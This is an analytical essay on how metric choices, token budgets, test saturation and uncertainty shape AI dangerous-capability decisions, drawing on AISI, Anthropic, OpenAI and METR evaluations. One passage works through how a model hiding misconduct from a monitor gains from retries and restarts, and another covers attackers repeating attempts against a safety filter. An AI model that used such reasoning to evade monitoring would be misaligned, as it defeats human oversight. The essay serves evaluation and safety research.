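In March 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute published a study of seven models attacking simulated networks. One was a corporate network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, which the researchers estimated would take a human expert about 14 hours. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, and Opus 4.6 then averaged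 about 16 steps.

The larger budget therefore added about six steps, while 18 months of better models had added about eight at the smaller budget. At that average pace, a tenfold increase in budget matched about 13 months of progress. Increasing the budget required no special skill from the operator, and the researchers saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. If a developer had agreed to act when a model averaged 12 steps, Opus 4.6 would be below that threshold with 10 million tokens and above it with 100 million, crossing it at about 24 million. The same model can therefore fall on either side of a threshold that doesn't specify a budget.

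The institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on this network in April, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The same attempts therefore show a new ability appearing between one model and the next when measured by complete attacks, but an improvement of a little over a third when measured by average steps.

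The number of complete attacks matters most for a safety decision, because an attacker who gets two thirds of the way through a network may not get what they came for. The average number of steps completed is still the better early warning, since it rose for more than a year while the number of complete attacks stayed at zero. The success rate is also very uncertain, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

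The test network was easier to attack than many real targets because it had no defenders responding and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore can't establish that the model would succeed against a well-defended company. A failure within the limit of 100 million tokens also doesn't show that the model is incapable of the attack, because a well-funded attacker can use more.

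Small budgets weaken rule-out tests the most. In the invented example, 95% of dangerous models pass the rule-out test, and a failure lowers the developer's estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 2%. If a tight budget cuts the pass rate to 50% for dangerous models and 20% for safe ones, a failure lowers that estimate only to 14%.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. The Critical level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI did not say that Astra could do this. Its framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical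 model, so waiting for proof could have meant developing a dangerous model without them.

### When models pass every test

Tests of dangerous capabilities stop being useful once models can easily pass them. Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, was a standard cyber test until Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic gave it. Tests of AI research have also become too easy. In one of Anthropic's, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Anthropic set the threshold at four times faster, which it estimated would take a skilled person four to eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 made the program 34 times faster.

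Anthropic nevertheless determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, which at the time concerned replacing entry-level researchers. The two findings are compatible because optimizing one program is only a small part of a researcher's job. Once safe models pass a rule-out test as often as dangerous ones, a pass no longer helps the developer tell them apart, so the developer needs other evidence.

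In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out this threshold with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". One was a survey that asked Anthropic's staff what the model could do. METR (2026) reviewed the resulting risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but did not agree that the report had established this. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Earlier METR research had also found that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

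A small survey is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, even if everyone answers accurately. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees thinks a model can replace a junior researcher, the share of all staff who think so could still be as high as 17%. METR based its agreement partly on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

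Anthropic faced the same difficulty in its August risk report. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in it than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

METR's own evaluations also combine scores with other evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. In one, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. Another tested conceptual reasoning, and a third was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The benchmark scores provide plenty of data on whether the model is better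 than the last one, but none of them translates directly into the share of a research team's work that the model could do.

### AI research: a threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research is crossed if a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It is also crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which means that Anthropic must "observe or expect" the rate of progress to double, and that automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.

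The two routes can give different answers, as METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 illustrates. Based on what it knew on September 23, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. That judgment bears on the first route, but a company can double its rate of progress with models that still need human researchers.

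To judge the second route, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October. It examined surveys, staffing, computing power, and performance data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

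Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic's cutoff of 2 lies in the middle of this range, so the choice of analysis can determine whether the acceleration meets it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which would easily satisfy the second requirement if the first were met.

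If Anthropic waited until every analysis gave at least 2, it would wait until the central estimate was about 3.6, assuming the range keeps the same proportions.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the method. Anthropic compares current progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research. The second comparison guards against choosing a slow period as the baseline. For example, comparing progress before and after the 2024 speed-up in Epoch AI's index would have shown the rate nearly doubling, although the likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models.

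In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that the threshold requires progress to speed up. Suppose the rate of progress would have halved without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to its former level. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the earlier trend might just be continuing. The company said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

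Researchers' output can grow much less than the amount of code they produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his personal view, calculated that coding tools had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. For example, if research output grows as the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives exactly twice the output. If output depends more strongly on code, the increase is larger. Doubling researchers' output wouldn't by itself meet Anthropic's threshold, since it need not double progress.

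#### What Anthropic concluded

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was still well below its human engineers at AI research. In August, it reported publicly that AI was accelerating its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

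The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it determines which side of the threshold the company is on. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

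In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, based on METR's findings and the policy's wording, the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Three days later, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic still did not treat the threshold as crossed. Mowshowitz strongly disputed that decision.

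In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough. Anthropic did not concede that METR's estimate of current progress was right.

When the danger is an accelerating process, a company that acts on expectations can respond sooner than if it waited for benchmark results. Benchmarks measure models that already exist, and the company may have used those models for months by the time an evaluator has enough results to establish a trend. But outsiders cannot check an expectation as they could check a score. Anthropic could have announced the same expectation a few months earlier or later without contradicting any published number.

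The announcement matters because, under the policy, a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable". Anthropic must then obtain an outside review of any risk report from which it has removed important information. Anthropic also takes on some commitments that depend on its competitors. For example, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk.

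### The case for judgment, and the objections

In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance in its policy, explaining that such tests can miss new risks or set off alarms far too early. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it was impractical for its board to approve them in advance. During the policy's first year, staff had replaced the tasks it named with ones they considered better. Some evaluations that year had also left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, so they may have underestimated the model's capabilities.

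The current policy instead calls for a strong overall argument about risk. Anthropic acknowledges as a drawback that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

Judgment can make a company more cautious than its tests require. Anthropic could have released Claude Opus 4 without the stricter protections under a strict reading of its cutoffs. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra before it had established that Astra had a Critical capability.

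It can also make a company less cautious. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to modify or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed one if it is obviously risky. He would prefer them to honour the threshold in both cases, because a commitment that applies only when the company agrees with it does little to constrain the company. Anthropic's July 2026 revision narrowed the circumstances in which it would count the research threshold as crossed, but it declared that threshold met four months later, so the revision did not enable it to avoid the threshold.

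The policy's consequences have also become weaker. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. Without an automatic pause, crossing a threshold changes less, but it is also easier for a company to admit, which may make its statements more candid.

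*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a similar objection, that the framework doesn't give details of the capability evaluations. A reader can know the wording of the threshold and the safeguards that follow from it without knowing what score would lead OpenAI to apply those safeguards.

Outside reviewers only partly solve this problem. METR could publish its main conclusions about acceleration at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. For the shorter evaluations of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, METR drafted the summaries, Anthropic could review and edit them, and METR approved the final text.

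Reviewers can also agree with a verdict but reject the reasoning behind it. METR did this in its May review of the February risk report, and again in October when it reviewed the August report's case that misaligned models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. METR's best guess in October was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. A "low risk" verdict that depends on limited capabilities becomes less secure as models become more capable, even if their alignment and safeguards stay the same.

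## Which metric choices mislead safety decisions?

Suppose a developer tests a model on four worrying tasks, and it succeeds on 90%, 30%, 2% and 0.1% of attempts, respectively. The developer has agreed to act if the average score reaches 50%. The table shows four ways to score this model, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Task | One attempt | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 | All of 10 |
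|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 0.0006% |
| C | 2% | 18% | 87% | 0% |
| D | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 54% | 74% | 9% |

The model is well below the 50% cutoff with one attempt per task and above it with ten, so "act at 50%" is incomplete unless the rule also sets the number of attempts. The best way to choose that number is to ask how the harm would happen, especially how many tries someone would get and what would happen to them after a failed one.

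### When one success is enough

Pass@k is the right score when a single success does the damage and failures have little consequence for the attacker, as when someone probes a badly monitored server. In that case, k should be the number of attempts a realistic attacker could make. On task C, the single-attempt score of 2% would understate the chances of an attacker with 100 attempts by a factor of more than 40.

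The rule runs into trouble when the attacker can't tell which attempt worked. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for this case. Suppose a checker accepts right answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, and the user picks one accepted answer at random. If each of $N$ attempts is right with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right], \qquad a = \tau p, \quad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

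Here $s$ is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, and $a/s$ is the share of accepted attempts that are right. More attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts at least one, but they don't change $a/s$, so the success rate can't exceed $a/s$.

If the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, only 27% of accepted attempts on task C are right, so the attacker's chance of success stays below 27% however long the model runs. Averaged over the four tasks, success with 100 attempts falls from 74% to 54%, the same rate a perfect checker would give with ten attempts. Asking several AI models to check the answer may not help much, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one maths test fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

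Wrong answers can also harm the attacker. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programming problems where some faulty solutions pass the available tests. When they assigned a penalty to each faulty solution, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. It could be zero if the penalty for a faulty solution exceeded the benefit of a correct one. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that flawed solutions that pass an automatic check are more common on harder benchmarks, and that extra sampling doesn't eliminate them. Pass@k may therefore overstate the danger most on the hardest tasks.

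This is not very reassuring, because an attacker may be able to try more than one accepted answer. On task C, five accepted answers give a 79% chance that at least one is right. For a laboratory procedure, the relevant k is therefore the number of procedures someone could carry out, and the relevant success rate is that of the procedures that pass checking.

### When every attempt has to work

Some tasks fail at the first mistake. A model that tries to hide misconduct from a monitor over ten actions has to avoid detection on every one, so the natural score is all-k reliability, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If the model had a 90% chance of avoiding detection on each action, independent of the others, it would get through all ten about 35% of the time.

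But this holds only if the model can't retry after a failure. If it can try each action up to three times before anyone notices, its chance of success rises to 99.9% per action and 99% over all ten. If it can't repeat an action but can restart the whole sequence, ten attempts also give it a 99% chance of at least one clean run. A developer who argues that a model is too unreliable to be dangerous has to show that it can't retry in either way.

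A safety filter has to stop every attempt, so its all-k reliability (the chance that it blocks all k attempts) is one minus the attacker's pass@k. The block rate per attempt can therefore mislead, because a filter that blocks 99.9% of attempts has only a 37% chance of stopping all 1,000 independent attempts.

### When the purpose is to warn

Suppose the developer's next model has log-odds of success 1 higher on every task. On task D, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.27%. A test of 100 attempts per model would most likely record no successes for either one. A continuous score, such as the share of steps completed or the log-probability of a correct solution, is more likely to detect the improvement.

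Such a score, however, may not track anything harmful. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call loss an opaque measure of capability because it is defined in terms of information, and it isn't clear how that translates into usefulness. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the problem to surrogate endpoints in medicine. A better blood test result is evidence that a drug saves lives only if the test predicts survival in the patients concerned.

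The forecasts of rare behaviour by Jones and colleagues show why the choice of proxy matters. One proxy is the probability of a fixed harmful sentence, which misses other wordings. Another is the probability of a key word within that sentence. This probability is higher and takes the same compute to measure, but using it means assuming that the attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer. Sampling full responses measures the behaviour most directly but takes the most compute.

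A reasonable compromise is to let a continuous score trigger more testing, but base decisions about safeguards on success rates and other direct evidence. The score deserves more weight if it rose before success rates did in earlier models on similar tasks, as the average number of steps completed did in the UK institute's network attack tests.

### Errors that give false reassurance

A test with no successes is easy to over-read. The limit of about $3/n$ on the true success rate approximates the exact one, at which $n$ failures in a row have a 5% chance:

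$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

$U$ is 26% after 10 failures, about 3% after 100, and 0.3% after 1,000. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same formula to software that reads financial documents and calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 cases without an error.

Safety decisions often require a stronger result because the attacker gets several tries. To be 95% confident that an attacker with $k$ attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, an evaluator needs to see about $58k$ test attacks fail and none succeed. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that is roughly 5,840 test attacks.

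A clean result is also less reassuring when the harm is rarer. Kaur calculates that on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a model that complies with 1% of such requests would produce a clean result only 0.5% of the time, but one that complies with 0.1% would do so 59% of the time. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model's compliance rate is 1% and an 80% chance that it is 0.5%, a clean result lowers the chance of the higher rate from 20% to 2%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, that chance falls only to 16%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

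All this assumes independent prompts, but real benchmarks contain many variations on a few templates. If the 520 prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between responses within a family, they carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The choice of what to count can also mislead. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses in 4 cases out of 328 prompts, but the company sampled five responses per prompt. As Kaur points out, readers can't work out the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

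A skilled tester who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. That trial can still be very informative if the method separates dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose the method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, a failed attack should lower that estimate to 3%. If the method also succeeds against 85% of safe models, the same failure lowers the estimate only to 14%. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a failed attack reassuring. Evaluators also need to try the method on a model known to have the capability, and Kaur says that developers almost never report the results of that test.

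#### Averages

The 31% average in the four-task example hides a task that the model completes nine times out of ten. If only task A could hurt anybody, no average over the four tasks is a sensible basis for a decision. Averages also distort estimates of pass@k, as they did for Codex. For a Llama model in Iyengar's study, estimated pass@10 on maths problems was 96% when calculated from the average success rate, but 61% when calculated from the rates on individual problems.

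Jones and colleagues define three ways to summarise risk across a whole deployment. Worst-query risk is the highest probability of harmful behaviour on any one request, behaviour frequency is the share of requests whose probability of harmful behaviour exceeds a set cutoff, and aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful response overall. The two deployments compared next each have 10,000 requests, and the cutoff for behaviour frequency is 50%.

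| | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 0.01% probability | 0.01% | 0% | 63% |
| One request has a 63% probability, the rest none | 63% | 0.01% | 63% |

A developer who looked only at worst-query risk would call the first deployment safe, though it is as likely as the second to produce a harmful response. Blocking one request would fix the second deployment but barely reduce the risk in the first.

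#### Saturated tests

The way evaluators score a test can hide progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology troubleshooting test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when OpenAI asked them to choose a single correct option. When the test's designers required the models to identify every correct option, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The question sets differed slightly, but the two models can still be compared within each version. Anyone who saw only the easier, single-answer version would have thought that this dangerous capability had stopped growing.

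#### Choosing the metric afterwards

A developer with the four-task results could report either 9% or 74% and defend the choice. Repeating a test gives the developer the same freedom. If a model's true score is exactly at the cutoff, each independent run has about an even chance of landing below it, so a developer who can pick the lowest of five runs will get a score below the cutoff about 97% of the time. This can happen without bad faith, because people look harder for faults in a test that gives an unwelcome answer.

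#### Logits offered as evidence about behaviour

Interpretability results can also mislead when the evidence is in logits but the safety claim is about what a model does. Suppose an intervention lowers the logit difference between complying with a harmful request and refusing it by 3. If the difference starts at −2, the chance of compliance falls from 12% to 0.7%, ignoring other outputs, but the model would still almost certainly comply at least once in 1,000 requests. If it starts at 6, the model still complies 95% of the time after the intervention. The faults of logit difference as a measure add to this problem and can also make a harmless component look alarming. Testing a claim about behaviour requires sampling full responses with the settings and number of attempts that users would have.

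### Errors that give false alarm

Pass@k gives false alarms when k is larger than the number of attempts any attacker could make, or when the score assumes a perfect way to check answers that nobody outside the test would have. Looking for the worst result among many tasks also often causes false alarms. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 20% on each of 50 tasks, and the evaluator makes five attempts at each. There is a 95% chance that at least one task will have a measured success rate of 60% or more. Evaluators who avoid averages because they could hide a dangerous task therefore need to retest the tasks that stand out before acting on the results.

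In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They let evaluators choose the summary score, but expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative in most cases. They also say the maximum may deserve extra weight, since one dangerous answer could have serious consequences. However, the maximum tends to rise with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 47% and a standard deviation of 8 points, the best of 10 runs will average about 59% and the best of 100 about 67%. Two developers could therefore report different maximums for identical models, so evaluators need to report the number of runs with the score, as the standard specifies.

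False alarms do less harm than missed dangers, but they delay useful models and lead staff to discount the next alarm. Kaur proposes weighing the two errors explicitly. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds of danger are below 1 to 100. If the developer starts with a 20% belief that the model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4, the evidence has to shrink those odds by a factor of 25. When a dangerous model has a harm rate of 1% and a safe one has a rate of 0.5%, this takes about 640 prompts without a harmful response. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes about 6,400.

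### When two reasonable metrics give opposite answers

Governments may want to know whether the capability gap between the most expensive models and cheaper ones is growing or shrinking. If it is growing, rules for a few companies might cover the most dangerous capabilities. If it is shrinking, many more developers will eventually have those capabilities. Fogelson and colleagues show that the answer can depend entirely on the metric.

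Better hardware and algorithms help both frontier developers, whose spending on training grows exponentially, and developers on a fixed budget, but the two groups improve at different speeds. On any metric with an upper limit that performance approaches, such as accuracy, the gap between them must eventually close because the leader's score cannot pass the limit. On a metric without a limit, the gap may persist or grow indefinitely. Under mild conditions, it closes on such a metric only if performance grows more slowly than $\log \log C$, where $C$ is training compute.

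Their main illustration uses METR's time horizons and assumes the older doubling time of seven months. The fixed-budget developer starts level with the frontier at GPT-4, then moves along the same trend at 55% of the frontier's speed. The table applies their constants to one-hour tasks.

| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Gap in success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
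| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 22 points |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 33 points |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 7 points |

The gap in horizon keeps growing, while the gap in success widens and then nearly disappears, even though both come from the same assumed trend. Fogelson and colleagues call the results stylized estimates, not forecasts, and the model leaves out innovations that companies keep secret. The first two rows show both gaps growing for the first four years, so an observer could not tell from that period's data which metric would later show convergence.

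The better metric depends on the harm. If most of the damage becomes possible once a model can reliably guide a novice through a fixed procedure, success on that procedure is the better metric, and a lead at the frontier offers only temporary protection. Export controls on computer chips would then delay the capability but not prevent it. If the damage grows with the number of targets attacked or the speed of attack, it may have no ceiling, and frontier models could remain distinctly more dangerous than others.

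Fogelson and colleagues note that the frequency of misaligned behaviour has an upper limit, but the harm per incident may grow as models become more capable. Suppose the frequency starts at 8% and halves with each generation, while the harm per incident triples. After three generations, the frequency has fallen to 1% but the expected harm has risen by a factor of 3.4, so a chart of frequency alone would wrongly suggest that safety was steadily improving.

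### Error bars, margins and rules fixed in advance

Current guidance mostly asks developers to state their uncertainty and to make commitments before they see the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) noted that question-and-answer tests usually lacked error bars and recommended ways to calculate them. Error bars matter even more for claims about improvement than for claims about one model. Kaur calculated that a comparison on AdvBench would detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% only 23% of the time, and that detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

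According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to quantify a safety margin that allows for gaps in their evaluations and for people getting around their safeguards, which error bars leave out. The margin also has to cover progress between tests. Suppose the dangerous level is a 50% success rate and each new model raises the log-odds by 1. A margin of 10 percentage points would be too small, because a model just under 40% could have a successor at 64%. To get a full generation's warning, the developer has to act when the true success rate reaches 27%. In a test of 100 attempts, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate is below 27% only if the model succeeded 19 times or fewer. A dangerous level of 50% therefore requires action at an observed score of about 20%, before any allowance for weak testing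 methods or broken safeguards.

Fixing metrics in advance keeps results from influencing the choice. Kaur wants developers to register the harms, the rates they need to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule before testing. McCaslin and colleagues ask which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether the developer set them beforehand. Reed and colleagues compared three spring 2025 reports, on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with that standard. None of the reports concretely specified what results would have overturned its conclusions.

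The European code partly does this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's risk tiers must be measurable and defined beforehand, so that companies can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. But the companies still decide what level of risk is acceptable, so they could commit to a lenient cutoff and keep to it.

Anthropic fairly objects that tests named in advance soon go out of date, but this applies to the tasks more than to the rules for scoring them. A developer can fix the number of attempts, the unit of counting, the treatment of refusals and the cutoff in advance, and leave the tasks open. When it replaces a test, it can run the old and new versions on the same model and publish both scores, so readers can see how much of any change in the verdict came from the change of test.
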